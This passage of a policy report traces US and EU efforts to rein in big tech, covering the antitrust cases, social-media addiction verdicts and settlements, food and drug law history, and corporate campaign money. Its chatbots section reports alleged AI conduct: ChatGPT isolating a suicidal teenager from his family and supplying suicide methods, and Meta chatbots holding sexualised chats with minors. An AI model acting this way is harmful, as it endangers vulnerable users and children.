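The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell both products. She had worried in court that an appeal would delay a sale, and on 2 September 2026 she ordered only conduct remedies. The remedies aim to limit Google's ability to favour itself and advertisements from its own servers over those from rivals (Law360, *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*). Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expects Google's control of the market to continue. The Justice Department praised the order but did not rule out an appeal (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*).

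The European Commission reached a different conclusion about much the same conduct. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. Constantin (2026) notes in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the Commission thought only selling part of the business would solve the problem.

### Meta

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which the agency had allowed at the time. The FTC had strong evidence of motive, including a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

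The difficulty in the FTC's case against Meta was the market, which the agency defined as personal social networking, meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. It counted Snapchat as a competitor but not TikTok or YouTube. In 2021 Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint because it gave almost no support for the claim that Facebook held more than 60 percent of this market. The FTC filed a better complaint, and the case went to trial in spring 2025.

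Boasberg ruled for Meta that November. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial, whatever it had been before. By then most people used Facebook and Instagram largely to watch recommended videos from strangers, much as they used TikTok, and when one of these apps stopped working, many switched to another. With TikTok counted in the market, Meta's share was too small to make it a monopolist. According to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), Meta says in its appeal brief that friends now account for less than 15 percent of posts in Facebook's feed and 5 percent in Instagram's. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still asking the appeals court to revive the case in October 2026.

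The ruling supports Wertheimer's view that platforms compete hard for attention. It also means a company can escape liability if its market changes faster than a court can hear the case, so any monopoly Meta may have had in 2015 will never be remedied.

Skrmetti, who is Tennessee's attorney general, and Frazier fear that the same thing will happen in AI. The government has to prove that a purchase will reduce competition, but the buyer knows far more about its own plans, and nobody can reliably predict where AI is going. They suggest making dominant AI companies prove that a purchase is harmless. They also suggest approving some purchases on condition that the buyer sells the business later if the market becomes too concentrated. They accept that many founders start companies hoping to sell them, and that a stricter rule could discourage investment.

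### Amazon

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They accuse it of punishing sellers who offer lower prices on other sites, for example by burying their products in search results. If sellers respond by raising their prices elsewhere, shoppers on those sites pay more, even if they never use Amazon. The FTC and the states also say sellers effectively have to use Amazon's warehouses and delivery service for their goods to qualify for Prime.

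Amazon's federal antitrust trial is due to start in Seattle on 29 March 2027, according to Action Network's campaign letter *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. The letter also says Amazon asked the judge in October to dismiss part of the case. A related California trial was due to begin in January, but the judge there called this unrealistic, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes an argument over whether the federal trial must move as well.

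*Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026) reports that sellers say Amazon's fees and policies have got worse since the FTC sued. The FTC and 22 states have brought another suit accusing Amazon of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

| Case | Filed | Ruling on liability | Remedy | Time from filing |
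|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024, against Google | Conduct remedies, September 2025 | 4.9 years, or 5.1 to the final judgment |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025, against Google | Conduct remedies, September 2026 | 3.6 years |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, for Meta | None | 4.9 years to the FTC's loss |
| Amazon | September 2023 | None yet | None yet | 3.5 years to the planned trial |

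The Standard Oil case took four and a half years from filing to a Supreme Court decision, and today's enforcers are no faster despite having far more money.

### Tim Wu's programme

Wu, who worked on competition policy in the Biden White House, argues in *The Age of Extraction* and the interview about it for stronger measures than the courts have ordered. He would separate platforms from businesses that depend on them, so that a marketplace owner, for example, could not compete with its sellers. He would also bring back line-of-business limits, which keep a dominant company out of whole industries. His model is the federal action that pushed AT&T out of broadcasting, film and computing.

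Wu has also come to accept treating some mature platforms as public utilities. A regulator could then cap what they charge, and he mentions a 30 percent limit on what Amazon takes from sellers. But he is uneasy about this because setting prices is difficult and a regulated monopoly can become practically part of the government, which makes it almost impossible to challenge.

Wu's interviewer, the economist Luigi Zingales, suggested making platforms connect with their rivals, as telephone companies must. Wu thinks this works only where engineers can find a natural place to divide the system and the company cannot easily sabotage the connection. Zingales had seen that problem on the board of an Italian telecom company that had to open its network to competitors, and he concluded that someone else should own the network.

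### Objections to the programme

When Zingales asked why judges and regulators avoid structural separation, Wu answered, "Because they're cowards." In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that two judges found Google had broken the law but let it keep its "dangerous competitive weapons".

Precedent explains at least some of this caution. In 2000 a trial judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft, but a year later the appeals court in Washington threw out the order. The same court will now hear the Google search appeals. But Mehta had room to go further. He cited a leading antitrust treatise that says "more aggressive means" may be necessary to open monopolies that rest on network effects. Whether judges are being timid or following the law, Wu's programme would probably need new legislation, because it would apply to companies that have not lost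 an antitrust case.

Other critics think consumers would lose. Munger (2025), in *To Manage Platforms, We Must Abandon the Idea of “Perfect” Competition*, argues that neo-Brandeisians would accept worse and more expensive products in return for smaller companies, and that poorer consumers would suffer most. He points out that people once feared Walmart would destroy its competitors and then raise prices, but Amazon appeared and both companies kept cutting prices. Large companies may also be better at earning trust when buyers cannot check quality.

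This is a serious objection to breaking up companies just because they are big. It is less convincing against the four lawsuits, which accuse companies of making things worse or more expensive. Mehta found that Google had raised advertising prices and let quality decline, and the FTC says that Amazon's rules raise prices across the internet. But Munger's concern influenced the search remedies, since harm to consumers was one of Mehta's reasons for letting the payments continue.

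A further objection is that much of the platforms' power now comes from finance and government, which antitrust law barely addresses. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have invested billions in AI developers that also buy their computing services. In the search case, the Justice Department first proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. It later asked only for advance notice of new investments, and Judge Mehta refused even that because he saw no connection to the illegal conduct. The companies also sell computing to the military and can ask the US government for help abroad. Separating a marketplace from its owner's products would not change those ties to government. Limits on the lines of business a company can enter could cover some of the investments, but only if the law applied to partial ownership as well as full control.

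### The European Union's Digital Markets Act

The EU has tried to avoid long trials by setting out duties in advance. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission does not have to define a market or prove that a company abused its position. It designates a company as a gatekeeper if the company is large enough and runs an important service, such as a search engine, app store or social network. The law presumes this if the company meets three tests:

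- It had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service met those user thresholds in each of the last three years.

In September 2023 the European Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, and gave them six months to comply. A company can argue that it should be exempt from designation. Gatekeepers must not rank their own products above similar ones from rivals, or combine personal data from different services without users' consent. They must let users remove preinstalled apps, and let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines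 can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue, or 20 percent for repeated violations. If a company breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can order it to sell part of its business.

The Commission opened its first investigations in March 2024. Thirteen months later it fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers, and Meta €200 million for making users either pay or let it combine their data for advertising. Rules set in advance seem to save time, since the Commission's ordinary antitrust case over Google's advertising technology took more than four years from formal opening to fine.

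The fines against Apple and Meta were each only about 0.14 percent of the company's annual revenue, and both companies challenged them in court. Apple changed its terms and introduced new fees, which developers also criticised. Meta agreed in December 2025 to offer users a choice with less personalised advertising. The Commission told Google in March 2025 that the company appeared to be favouring its own services in search results, but had not reached a final decision by the end of that year. After the advertising technology fine, Trump threatened the EU with tariffs if it did not stop penalising American companies.

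The act does not list generative AI as a separate kind of service. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must share search data with rivals, including chatbots, and how it must give other AI assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses. Wu calls the act the closest thing to a general utility law for platforms, but still "a very partial approach".

### Enforcing the orders

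Google changed some of its behaviour before Mehta ordered it to. It removed the exclusive terms from its contracts with phone makers and carriers, and a few weeks before the remedies hearing it told three Android partners that they could promote rival AI assistants. So a law can change a powerful company's conduct before any remedy is in force, but Google made these changes only after the government had proved a violation and a remedy was very likely.

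The FTC had money, documents and good lawyers in the Meta case and still lost, perhaps rightly, since it may have been wrong about the market. Enforcers could observe Google's conduct and prove a breach, even though Google had failed to preserve some of the evidence. They had much less success getting a strong remedy, because that decision belonged to judges who doubted their own ability to redesign an industry.

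Conduct remedies also need more supervision than a break-up usually does. Before Google shares its user data, enforcers must decide how to protect people's privacy, with advice from a technical committee. Google then has up to six months to build the system, and enforcers must check that it works. Wu points out that Google has a strong incentive to make the data useless to its rivals. Google says that enforcers are demanding more than Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. A break-up would still have required some supervision. After AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984, a federal judge spent more than a decade deciding which new businesses they could enter.

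## Consumer protection, from food and drug inspection to lawsuits over social media and chatbots

Antitrust law does little about a dangerous product whose makers compete fairly. Consumer protection law deals with the product itself. It can require inspectors to check a product before people use it, or let courts punish a seller who has misled or hurt someone. Theodore Roosevelt signed one law of each kind on 30 June 1906.

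### Meat inspectors and medicine labels

Upton Sinclair, a socialist writer, spent about seven weeks among Chicago's meatpacking workers and published *The Jungle* as a book in February 1906. He wanted the novel to win sympathy for the workers, but a few pages on diseased cattle and filthy sausage disturbed readers more. President Roosevelt distrusted Sinclair and sent two investigators, who confirmed much of what Sinclair had written about the dirt. Roosevelt then published their findings to break the packers' resistance to a bill.

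Jennifer Burns, quoted by the Niskanen Center, thinks Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 book about phones and teenagers' mental health, may one day rank with Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*. But Sinclair had an advantage that Haidt lacks, because Congress could respond to *The Jungle* within months by expanding an existing inspection service. The Department of Agriculture had inspected some meat since 1891, mainly to reassure foreign buyers.

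Under the Meat Inspection Act, a federal inspector examined each animal before slaughter and each carcass afterwards, condemned what was unfit and watched the packer destroy it. Meat without the inspectors' stamp could not legally cross a state line, so a packer who turned the inspector away lost most of his market without any court action. Congress permanently set aside $3 million a year for inspection, so the inspectors' budget did not need renewing each year. That was thirty times Congress's first appropriation for the Interstate Commerce Commission. As concessions to the packers, taxpayers would pay for the inspections and cans would not have to carry a date.

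Inspectors on site could still miss contaminated meat because for most of the century they relied on sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect most bacteria. The department began to require laboratory testing only after hamburgers from one restaurant chain infected hundreds of people in 1993 and killed four children.

The Pure Food and Drug Act covered far more products but supervised them far less. It banned adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs from interstate trade and required medicine labels to state how much alcohol, opium, cocaine and certain other drugs they contained. Nobody had to approve a product before it went on sale. The Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry collected samples, tested them and gave the seller a hearing. If the department still thought the seller had broken the law, a federal prosecutor took the case to court. The fine for a first illegal shipment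 was at most $200.

Harvey Wiley, the bureau's chief chemist, had campaigned for such a law for more than twenty years. From 1902 he fed preservatives such as borax to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad, and recorded how ill they became. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) that the bureau won its powers through its reputation. Wiley made allies of women's clubs, state chemists, doctors, journalists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which objected to the alcohol in patent medicines. This made it politically risky to refuse him. On Carpenter's account, the law was partly the work of an agency that already had expertise and allies, including a moral movement.

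In 1911 the Supreme Court took away much of the Pure Food and Drug Act's power over medicines. Prosecutors had charged a Kansas City man named Johnson with misbranding tablets he sold as a cancer treatment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, held that the act covered false statements about what a medicine contained, but not about what it would cure. Congress banned "false and fraudulent" claims of a cure the next year, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, which was hard to do if he said he believed in his remedy.

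### The 1937 deaths and review before sale

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the liquid's taste, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was safe, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

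The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had taken over the work of Wiley's bureau, sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to trace the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. They recovered most of it. The FDA could legally seize the product because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, was false. An elixir contains alcohol, and this one did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to act. Massengill paid a fine of about $26,000.

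A bill to replace the 1906 act had been before Congress since 1933. It passed in June 1938 and required companies to show the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could go ahead after 60 days unless the agency objected or took more time, so the FDA's power was closer to a veto than to approval. Congress waited until 1962 to require explicit approval and proof that a drug worked. By then an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used the 1938 law to keep thalidomide off the American market. She repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better evidence while the drug was causing birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

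Review before sale may make patients wait years for a drug that would have helped them, and this harm is harder to see. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs and brought little benefit in return. But review also made companies produce the evidence, by testing a drug before they sold it. Before 1938, the government had to show that something was wrong with a drug already in people's homes.

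### Tobacco, the model for today's lawsuits

The lawyers now suing social media companies are following the model of tobacco litigation, in which courts acted before any federal agency had authority over cigarettes. Smokers began suing in the 1950s and for four decades won almost nothing, largely because jurors thought they had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued instead to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers, so the companies could not blame the plaintiff for choosing to smoke. Other states followed. Leaked papers and millions of pages of internal documents obtained through the lawsuits showed how much the companies had known about addiction and disease.

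In November 1998 the largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states; the other four had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that for as long as they sold cigarettes. They gave up billboards, cartoon characters, branded clothing and payments to have cigarettes appear in films. They also closed their main lobbying body and paid for a foundation that ran advertisements against smoking.

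Smoking fell, especially among the young. About 36 percent of high school students smoked in 1997 and just under 20 percent in 2009, while the adult rate fell from about 24 percent to 21. Price probably mattered more than the advertising limits. The companies passed the cost of the settlement on to smokers, immediately raising prices by 45 cents a pack. States also added taxes and bans on smoking indoors. Cigarette makers more than doubled their marketing spending in the five years after the settlement, mostly on discounts to offset the higher prices. The states spent only a small part of the settlement money on preventing smoking, and because their payments rose and fell with cigarette sales, they gained a financial interest in the industry's survival.

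The settlement also did not regulate the cigarette itself, including its nicotine levels and additives, and it could not govern products not yet invented. An earlier deal, in 1997, would have confirmed the FDA's authority over tobacco, but it needed an act of Congress, and the bill failed in the Senate. The FDA had tried to regulate tobacco under its existing powers over drugs and devices, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it that authority. Congress did so in 2009, allowing the FDA to set standards for what went into cigarettes and review new products before sale, with the work funded by fees on the industry.

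Even then the regulator could be slow. The FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016 but postponed the deadline for makers to apply for permission. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of high school students who vaped rose from about 12 percent to over 27 percent. Lawyers stepped in again. *Unfriended*, a note in the Southern California Law Review, describes how school districts sued the e-cigarette maker JUUL for creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that damages the public's health or safety. After JUUL settled for $1.7 billion, districts brought the same claim against social media companies.

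### How a design claim gets round Section 230

Social media companies had a defence that cigarette makers lacked. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a mother sues Instagram because other users' posts encouraged her daughter's eating disorder, she will usually lose. Lawyers therefore sue over features the company itself built, such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos, night-time notifications, and filters that reshape a face. They argue that a careful company would have foreseen the harm to children and designed the product differently, or at least warned people.

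Critics reply that nobody can separate the design from the posts. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* quotes Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who imagines an Instagram with the same endless scroll and autoplay, but where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would be addicted to it. Platformer then imagines an Instagram that keeps the harmful posts but sends no notifications and makes users tap a button to see each post. Fewer people would probably be harmed. Both can be right, since the injury may require the content and the design together. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to show only that the design was a substantial factor in causing the injury.

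In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson compares the distinction to the one between what a book contains and how the printer made it. He says the distinction exists in earlier cases, but its boundary is unsettled. It is clearest for a notification at 2 a.m. and least clear for a recommendation algorithm, because changing the algorithm also changes what people see.

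Courts have mostly accepted the design theory so far. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously let the state's design claims against Meta proceed, according to Mass Law Blog. Eric Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, writes that the decision "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" Section 230's protection in that state. In August the federal appeals court for the western states refused to stop more than 3,000 suits, but only because the companies had appealed too early. The court did not decide whether Section 230 applies, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The theory could still fail in that court, which ruled in 2025 that the dating app Grindr was immune from a defective design suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts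 Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*.

A platform that loses its Section 230 defence may still have a First Amendment defence. Another federal appeals court has held that TikTok's recommendations are the company's own speech. Section 230 does not cover them, because it applies only to other people's information, but the First Amendment might protect them.

### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

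The first individual user's case to reach a verdict went to trial in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child, which worsened her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, after five weeks, the jury found Meta and Google negligent. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Meta's share was 70 percent, according to Tech Brew's *What will social media look like in the future?* (2026). That is about $4.2 million, which Meta takes in roughly every eleven minutes.

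Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the companies' Section 230 argument in June and refused them a new trial, as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports. Both companies have appealed. The verdict matters mainly because the case was a bellwether, a test case that helps the two sides estimate what similar claims are worth. More than 3,000 cases are pending in the California courts and more than 3,000 in a federal court.

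New Mexico's case against Meta did not depend on one person's injury. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in December 2023 for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms and for creating a public nuisance. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains how the jury reached its $375 million penalty on 24 March. Jurors had to decide how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platforms without proper warning of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. They settled on 75,000 and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. About 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the state used Instagram each month.

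The documents in evidence would have been very hard to get without a lawsuit. An internal Meta presentation from 2022 reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. A 2019 document on inappropriate contact with children reported that 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it to treat young people, which brought the total to $942 million. He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, and told Meta to prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with them.

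The measures he refused to order show the limits of a court more clearly. He found that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations contribute to addictive use among teenagers, but he left all three in place. Meta was the only platform in the case, so he thought restrictions might ruin its business while teenagers moved to its competitors. He also thought that changing how the platforms present content could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. On age checks for younger teenagers, he wrote that "the regulatory solutions to these problems lie in the executive and legislative branches", and he pointed out that parliaments, not judges, had set the age limits in Australia and Europe.

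Torrez had also asked for an independent monitor, but Biedscheid found the request too vague because the monitor would have chosen the standards as well as checked compliance with them. He told Meta to report twice a year and left the state to look for breaches, although he had already found that New Mexico's law enforcement was short of resources. The order covers only one state and sets no deadline for Meta to introduce the features, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, and the company said it would appeal. Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited his office (KANW, 2026).

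### The states' settlement with Meta

A much larger case ended three weeks later. A coalition of states had sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, and the trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas announced its own settlement of more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

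The announced figure of about $17 billion for the main settlement is a maximum. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payment schedules and found $12.2 billion guaranteed over ten years. Another $5 billion depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube accepting similar limits, and on payments by the most profitable of them. If they do, Meta's limits also tighten to one hour a day on each app.

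| | New Mexico judgment | Settlement with 51 jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $942 million | $12.2 billion guaranteed, up to $17.2 billion |
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Nights | No push notifications, 10pm to 7am | The same, and apps blocked from midnight to 6am unless a parent allows them |
| Feed | Algorithm, autoplay and infinite scroll unchanged | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, and parents can keep autoplay off |
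| Who checks | Meta reports to the court and the state | Independent auditor, whom Meta pays |
| Duration | 5 years | 5 years for the time limits, 10 for most other terms |

The states negotiated several terms that Biedscheid thought he could not impose, including an alternative feed and firm targets for age checks. Within a year, an age-checking method that Meta licenses from another company must mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. But the daily limit has large gaps. It excludes time spent on messages and any video of 22 minutes or longer, so Meta has a reason to steer teenagers towards long videos.

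The attorney general of Florida, which did not join the settlement, called the money "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. The article gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, and the annual guaranteed payments are about 0.6 percent of that. The tobacco settlement worked because it led cigarette makers to raise their prices, and people smoked less. Instagram is free, so the payments give teenagers no reason to use it less. Any benefit to their health has to come from the limits and from what the states do with the money.

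The settlement left individuals and school districts free to continue their suits, but few of the test cases reach a verdict. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that all four companies had settled with two teenagers, Kadence and Shawna, by early November, on confidential terms. A July test case had also ended before trial. Goldman told Bansal that such settlements defeat the purpose of a bellwether, because nobody learns what a jury would have decided. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner, believes Snap settled to keep thousands of internal documents from the public. If she is right, a company can pay to avoid the kind of disclosure that made the tobacco cases powerful.

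### Chatbots and suicide

Chatbot developers have a weaker claim to Section 230 because their own models generate the text. The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it. The defendants relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech, and let most of the case proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

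The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide, and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of the model, GPT-4o, to release it sooner. They also say that the company's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

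Proving causation is difficult in such cases, because a person who confides in a chatbot may already be in danger. But the conversations leave a written record, which gives a jury much more evidence than a history of scrolling. The suits also seem to have led companies to change their products before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine complaint, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

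California passed the first broad state law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. It took effect the following January and applies to systems that meet a user's social needs with humanlike conversation. The company that runs one must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service
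- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

From July 2027, companies must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. The office will publish the figures, but the law gives it no power to inspect a chatbot or fine a company. Enforcement is left largely to injured people, who can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law resembles the Pure Food and Drug Act more than the Meat Inspection Act, because it sets rules for what companies tell people and how they respond to danger but doesn't require anyone to examine the product before a teenager uses it.

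### Juries and attorneys general as regulators

These lawsuits have achieved more than Congress did in the same period, and they show that a law can be enforced without a specialised agency. Courts obtained internal documents, set penalties and ordered changes to products. Biedscheid noted that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the case. State attorneys general are also more independent than federal agencies, because a president cannot tell them to drop a case. An office that is too small to handle a case alone can hire a private firm, as New Mexico did with Motley Rice, whose founders had represented states against the tobacco industry.

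These lawsuits are slow, however. New Mexico's judgment came 32 months after its complaint, and the states' settlement took 34. A company can release and withdraw an AI model in less time. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, before any jury had heard the Raines' case.

A private lawsuit also needs an identifiable victim. Dickinson told Bansal that the companies have decent defences on causation, since a plaintiff can rarely show that a particular feature caused her harm. Attorneys general can avoid part of this problem by suing over deception or nuisance, as Torrez did, but they still need evidence that people have been misled or harmed. If a model could help someone attack a power grid but nobody has used it that way, there is no victim to sue for. An official with the power to test models before release could find the danger first, as Kelsey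 did by asking questions about thalidomide.

The best argument for relying on liability is that fear of damages can make a company careful before it harms anyone. That fear works less well when the likely payment is small compared with the profit, or when the harm could exceed the company's assets. Massengill faced private claims in 1937 and still did not test its elixir.

Juries hear from only two sides. Goldman, quoted in Platformer, points out that communities that benefit from social media had no voice in the trials, although a redesign could harm them. A federal agency writing a rule would normally have to publish a draft and consider comments from anyone affected. It could also bind all the platforms at once, which Biedscheid could not do. For the same reason, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in The Journal, says only Congress can make the protections permanent and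 apply them to every platform.

The attorneys general recognised that Meta would need supervision, so the settlement provides for an auditor. The auditor can question staff, examine internal data and require a plan to correct failures, and must publish a summary of each annual report. These are some of the powers of a regulator, but they apply only to Meta, and only in the places that signed. The auditor's term ends soon after the fifth report, when most of Meta's obligations will be about halfway through.

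## Limits on corporate money in politics, from the Tillman Act to AI super PACs

Seven months after Congress expanded federal inspection of slaughterhouses, it banned companies from giving money to federal election campaigns. But it provided no inspectors for the ban, and no agency had the job of enforcing it until the 1970s.

### The insurance scandal and the Tillman Act

In 1905 a New York legislative committee investigated the big life insurance companies, and the lawyer Charles Evans Hughes questioned the witnesses. George Perkins, a vice president of New York Life, admitted that the company had given about $48,000 to Theodore Roosevelt's presidential campaign the year before. Its main rivals had given too, and insurers also set money aside to influence state legislators. The money came from policyholders, many of whom had voted against Roosevelt. A Republican treasurer later estimated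 that companies had supplied almost three quarters of the party's 1904 campaign fund.

Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress to ban corporate political contributions. The resulting law is named after Benjamin Tillman, a Democratic senator from South Carolina and a white supremacist who had helped take the vote from Black citizens of his state. The Tillman Act of January 1907 made it a crime for any corporation to make a "money contribution" in connection with a federal election. A company could be fined up to $5,000, and an officer who consented could be fined up to $1,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

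To enforce the Tillman Act, prosecutors had to learn that a company had given money, but the act did not require anyone to report it. From 1910 party committees had to disclose their donors, but the House clerk who received the reports had no duty to check them. The ban also covered only money, so a company could lend a campaign its staff. An executive could give in his own name and get the sum back as a bonus. Prosecutions were rare, although a federal court in Pennsylvania upheld the law in 1916 in a case against a group of brewers. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson called the country's campaign finance laws "more loophole than law".

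The ban still had some value once prosecutors had evidence. Watergate investigators found that American Airlines, Goodyear, Gulf Oil and other companies had secretly given to Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign, and about twenty companies were convicted. American Airlines had given $55,000 of its own money and was fined $5,000, a maximum that had not changed in 65 years.

Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 1974. It has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation or seek a penalty. This stops either party from using the commission against the other, but it also lets either party block a case.

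### Direct election of senators and the secret ballot

Other reforms of the period changed how elections worked, and so needed much less policing. Until 1913 state legislatures chose US senators, so a company that wanted a friendly senator only had to win over a few dozen politicians. William Clark, a Montana copper magnate, gave up his seat in 1900 after a Senate committee found that his agents had bribed legislators. The Seventeenth Amendment let voters choose senators instead. A legislature could hardly evade this change in secret, because people would notice if the state held no election.

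Sean Gailmard and Jeffery Jenkins (2009) compared senators' votes before and after the Seventeenth Amendment, using the House, whose elections had not changed, as a comparison. They found that senators became more responsive to their states' voters. Senators also gained freedom to follow their own views, because ordinary voters watched them less closely than state legislators had. In *Electing the Senate* (2015), Wendy Schiller and Charles Stewart show how far money and party bosses had dominated the old system but question whether the amendment delivered the accountability its supporters promised.

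The secret ballot, which most states adopted around 1890, made it hard to buy votes because the buyer could no longer see how the seller voted. The economist Jac Heckelman (1995) estimated that it lowered turnout in elections for governor by about seven percentage points, which suggests that many people had voted only because someone paid them. Using newspaper reports from rural New York, Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser (1981) found that party workers instead began paying the other side's supporters to stay at home, because they could still check who had voted.

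### What a super PAC may do

The Tillman Act's ban on direct gifts to candidates is still law. In 1947 Congress also banned companies and unions from spending their own money to support or oppose a federal candidate. The Supreme Court struck down the 1947 ban in *Citizens United v. FEC* in January 2010. It reasoned that the government may limit political money only to prevent an exchange of money for official favours, and that spending independent of a candidate does not create that danger. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, an appeals court extended this reasoning to donations to independent groups.

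The two rulings made possible super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on advertisements for or against candidates. They may not give money to candidates, plan advertisements with them, or accept money from foreigners or federal contractors. They must report their donors to the FEC, but a donor can often stay hidden by giving through a nonprofit. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) reports that companies gave about $500 million directly to super PACs and similar committees for the 2026 elections, 37 percent of it from cryptocurrency businesses.

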